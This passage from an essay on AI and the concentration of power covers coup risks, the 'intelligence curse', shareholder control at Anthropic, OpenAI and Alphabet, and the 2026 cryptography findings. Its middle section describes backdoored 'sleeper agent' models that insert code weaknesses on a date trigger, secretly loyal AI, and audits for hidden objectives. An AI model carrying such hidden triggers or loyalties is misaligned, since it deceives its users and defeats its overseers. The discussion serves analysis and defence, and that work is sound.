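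Staff can also use this power on a leader's behalf. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Their threat forced the board, whose job was to oversee him, to bring him back within a week.

A secret is much more likely to leak when many people know it. Suppose an illegal plan needs 200 people, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If AI agents do most of the work and only five people need to know, that chance rises to 95%. People influence one another, so the actual figures would differ, but a smaller group would still find it easier to keep the secret.

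AI agents can refuse orders too. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude compares the model to the soldiers, officials and employees whose cooperation past power grabs needed, and asks it to refuse to help with illegitimate ones, even if Anthropic makes the request. But copies of one model will tend to make the same choice, unlike employees, who each decide for themselves. Whoever trains the model can therefore influence all the refusals at once, including by removing a rule like Anthropic's.

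For now, leaders need many people. Soldiers, police officers and power-station staff do physical work that software can't, and most programming at Google DeepMind still needs a human to steer or contribute.

### The argument of "AI-Enabled Coups"

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a small group might use AI to seize power illegally. They focus mainly on AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategic planning and hacking, and identify three risk factors.

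Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. A head of state who did this throughout the civil service and the armed forces would face fewer people able to refuse an unlawful order. Davidson and colleagues want developers and governments to adopt rules against AI systems helping with a coup, and technical measures to enforce those rules. Deciding what counts as unlawful is difficult, because an AI system that simply follows the law gives little protection against a leader who can first change the law or appoint the judges who interpret it.

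Somebody inside a developer could also give an AI system a secret loyalty, by training it to serve one person's interests without its users' knowledge. Experiments show that parts of this are possible. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. But responding to a date is much simpler than serving one person's interests across thousands of situations, and nobody has reported finding a secretly loyal model in use.

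Davidson and colleagues propose audits for such loyalties and stronger security inside developers. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) asked four teams to investigate a model with a hidden aim. Three teams found it, and the only team that failed could use the model but not examine its internal workings or training data. Auditors therefore probably need more access than customers have, and the developer decides whether to grant that access unless the law requires it.

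The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. Developers' staff always have a new model first, and safety policies can prolong that advantage. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of its Astra model to trusted testers at first. This restriction keeps the capabilities from criminals, but also from most people who might want to check on OpenAI or its testers. Davidson and colleagues recommend giving several independent groups access, publishing information about what models can do, and having governments buy AI from more than one supplier.

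Their argument explains how AI could remove obstacles to a coup, but not how likely a coup is. It is strongest for institutions where software already does much of the work, and weakest where success depends on armed people in the streets.

### The argument of "The Intelligence Curse"

Political power could also concentrate without anyone breaking the law. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare a future economy run on AI to states that depend on oil revenue. A government that can fund itself from oil has less reason to educate its people and keep them healthy than one that depends on taxes from workers, and people in oil states often do worse than those in more diverse economies. Drago and Laine expect companies and governments that earn their income from AI to face the same incentives.

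Suppose a government spends $100 on schooling that raises a pupil's lifetime earnings by $400 in today's money, and taxes earnings at 30%. It gets $120 back, so the spending pays for itself. If AI cuts the gain in earnings to $100, the government gets back only $30. It may still pay for the schooling because it cares about the pupil or wants the parents' votes, but it no longer has a financial reason to.

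Evidence on oil partly supports this comparison. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found that growing dependence on oil did not make them less democratic. Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that oil did hinder democracy from about 1980, after governments in many developing countries had taken over their oil industries. If they are right, oil's effect on democracy depends largely on who receives the money. AI income goes mainly to private companies in the United States, so the government has to tax it, and the companies can bargain over how much they pay.

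Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and kept them. In most democracies, pensioners no longer work but still receive a great deal of public money because they vote. Drago and Laine accept that institutions matter but doubt that institutions would stay strong if most people lost their economic bargaining power. They therefore want both more democratic institutions and technology that keeps people economically useful. Their thesis depends on AI replacing most work, which it has not yet done.

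### Who has final authority at the leading developers

If AI developers gain political power, it will matter a great deal who has final authority over them. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Voting rights | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
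| F (one share) | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |

Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors and the general vote elects the other three. Amazon and Google together own 28% of the company but have no general vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, puts each co-founder's Class A holding at about 240 million shares. The seven co-founders would then together own roughly a tenth of the company but control more than half of the general vote.

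Measured by voting power, the effective number of deciders in the general vote is one, as in Dumont and Caulier's example of the majority shareholder. That one holder is a group of founders. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that a majority of the continuing founders decides how to cast the Class F vote, so four are enough while all seven remain. If they can't agree, the share's votes divide the same way as the Class A votes. The share lapses once there have been fewer than three continuing founders for 90 days.

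The trustees also choose their own successors, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. The four trustees serving in October included Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. The trust can't set strategy or manage the company, and it has a board majority only when its seats are filled. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), in early October, before the public offering changed the rules, one of the trust's four board seats was vacant and the chief executive could break ties. If the trust's three directors had voted against the other three, he would therefore have made the decision.

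Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left. Anthropic has thus divided formal authority between two small groups, and employees help check one of them. The arrangement protects the founders from investors who think they are making a serious mistake as well as from those who want quick profits.

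OpenAI gives final authority to a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the foundation kept about 26% of the business and the right to appoint and remove all the company's directors. At first, nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the foundation's directors were largely overseeing themselves. At Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin held just over half of the votes at the end of 2024, through shares that carry ten votes each.

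These rights mostly give their holders power over directors. An executive who decides which model to train next may have more real authority over AI than a trustee who can replace a board member, because the executive knows what the model can do.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, a few people at AI companies and in the US government had to decide how to handle findings that could affect nearly everyone who uses the internet. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the new American standards for quantum-resistant encryption.

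The two companies restricted access to the findings, and they are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They consulted the government on what to disclose and when. They also tightened security around their most capable models and are adding safeguards so that the models won't help develop new attacks. Anthropic chose differently in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on two algorithms in detail. Those attacks didn't affect any system in use, so both decisions fit a policy of withholding what could do harm.

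The government's part is less clear. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, with any further work going to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports a request to pause and says it is unclear whether every laboratory complied. The NSA has disputed such reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

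Outsiders couldn't judge how serious the encryption flaws were that Anthropic and OpenAI said their models had found. On 2 December, three federal bodies including the NSA said there was no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate NSA notice called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two statements. A bank deciding how quickly to replace its encryption had to rely on people who wouldn't disclose everything they knew.

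The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but objects to slowing the research. She argues that cryptography became strong through open attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but events support her second point. Two laboratories found weaknesses independently, and VandeHei reports that Google, to a lesser extent, also told the government of unexpectedly fast progress.

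A pause could still help if it gave defenders time. Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish replacing their encryption until the first half of 2027, and many organisations will take longer. But an American pause wouldn't slow a foreign laboratory working independently. It would help more against theft, which VandeHei reports was one of the intelligence officials' fears. Restricting access to the results also deals with theft, without stopping the research.

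A few people made the decisive judgments here, but they didn't seize power. The companies reported what they had found, and the government warned the public within months. VandeHei's more troubling claim is that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them, which he likens to "a secret regulatory regime". That would restrain the developers, but legislators and courts can't easily check a regulator whose decisions they don't know about. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so early knowledge of a weakness could also help it spy.

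### Rivals, courts and legislatures

Every developer still has to take its rivals into account. Anthropic and OpenAI have similar numbers of business customers, and the cryptography findings show that one laboratory may soon discover what another has kept secret. Open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw, also limit a developer's power, but they give ordinary citizens less protection against someone with a better model and thousands of times as much computing power.

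States have already changed how an AI developer is governed. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI dropped a plan that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the business. California's later suit over the Hugging Face attack could force further changes, though courts usually act only after harm has occurred.

Legislatures can act earlier. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Such laws depend on officials willing to enforce them, so they offer more protection against a company than against a government that controls its own prosecutors.

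### Remedies and the objections to them

Competition policy aims to reduce dependence on a few suppliers, which economies of scale encourage. Regulators could stop large developers from buying their rivals and examine companies that have several roles, such as Google, which competes with Anthropic, sells it computing capacity and owns 13.4% of it. But competition also pushes companies to release models sooner and check less of their work, so a market with more developers could spread power more widely and still be more dangerous. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as showing that the company won't slow the development of its most advanced models unless the whole industry does.

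When everyone has AI but some people can run far more of it, governments could provide computing power to universities, small firms and public bodies. Cost is a serious obstacle. Zinner reports that Anthropic alone had $70.7 billion of contractual commitments due in the twelve months after September, and that nearly all of its longer-term commitments were for computing and infrastructure. A public programme of $1 billion a year would be 1.4% of that twelve-month total. It might pay for independent audits and some research, but it wouldn't let the public match a leading developer. The officials who allocated the computing power would also become gatekeepers.

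If capital takes most of the gains from AI, shared ownership would spread the income. Anthropic has put about 847 million shares, roughly 5% of the company, into a public benefit fund. At the closing price on 20 November, they were worth about $75 billion, or about $220 per person in the United States. The fund's shares carry no general vote, so even a much larger holding might give people no say. If a government held voting shares for its citizens instead, it would gain the control, and citizens would depend on it for income that it could cut. In 2016, for example, Alaska's governor halved the dividend that residents receive from the state's oil fund.

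Internal checks can help make up for the loss of people who could refuse orders. A developer could require several people to approve sensitive uses of its models, keep records that executives can't alter, and let outside auditors check the models for secret loyalties. California's act protects whistleblowers whose work involves assessing or managing serious safety risks, while other staff have to rely on older laws that protect people who report lawbreaking. But people can only report what they know about, and fewer will know what is happening as AI agents do more of the work. Developers could also train agents to report abuses, but an agent that misread an innocent instruction might expose private data or accuse someone falsely.

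Keeping more people informed also makes it harder to keep legitimate secrets. VandeHei reports that the cryptography secret stayed secret for months, which gave the government and the companies time to prepare. Having so few people informed would also have made it easier to hide an abuse. One compromise is to let a few inspectors from separate institutions, such as a court and a legislative committee, see everything, while the technical details stay restricted for everyone else. This works only if the inspectors understand what they see and don't all answer to the same leader.
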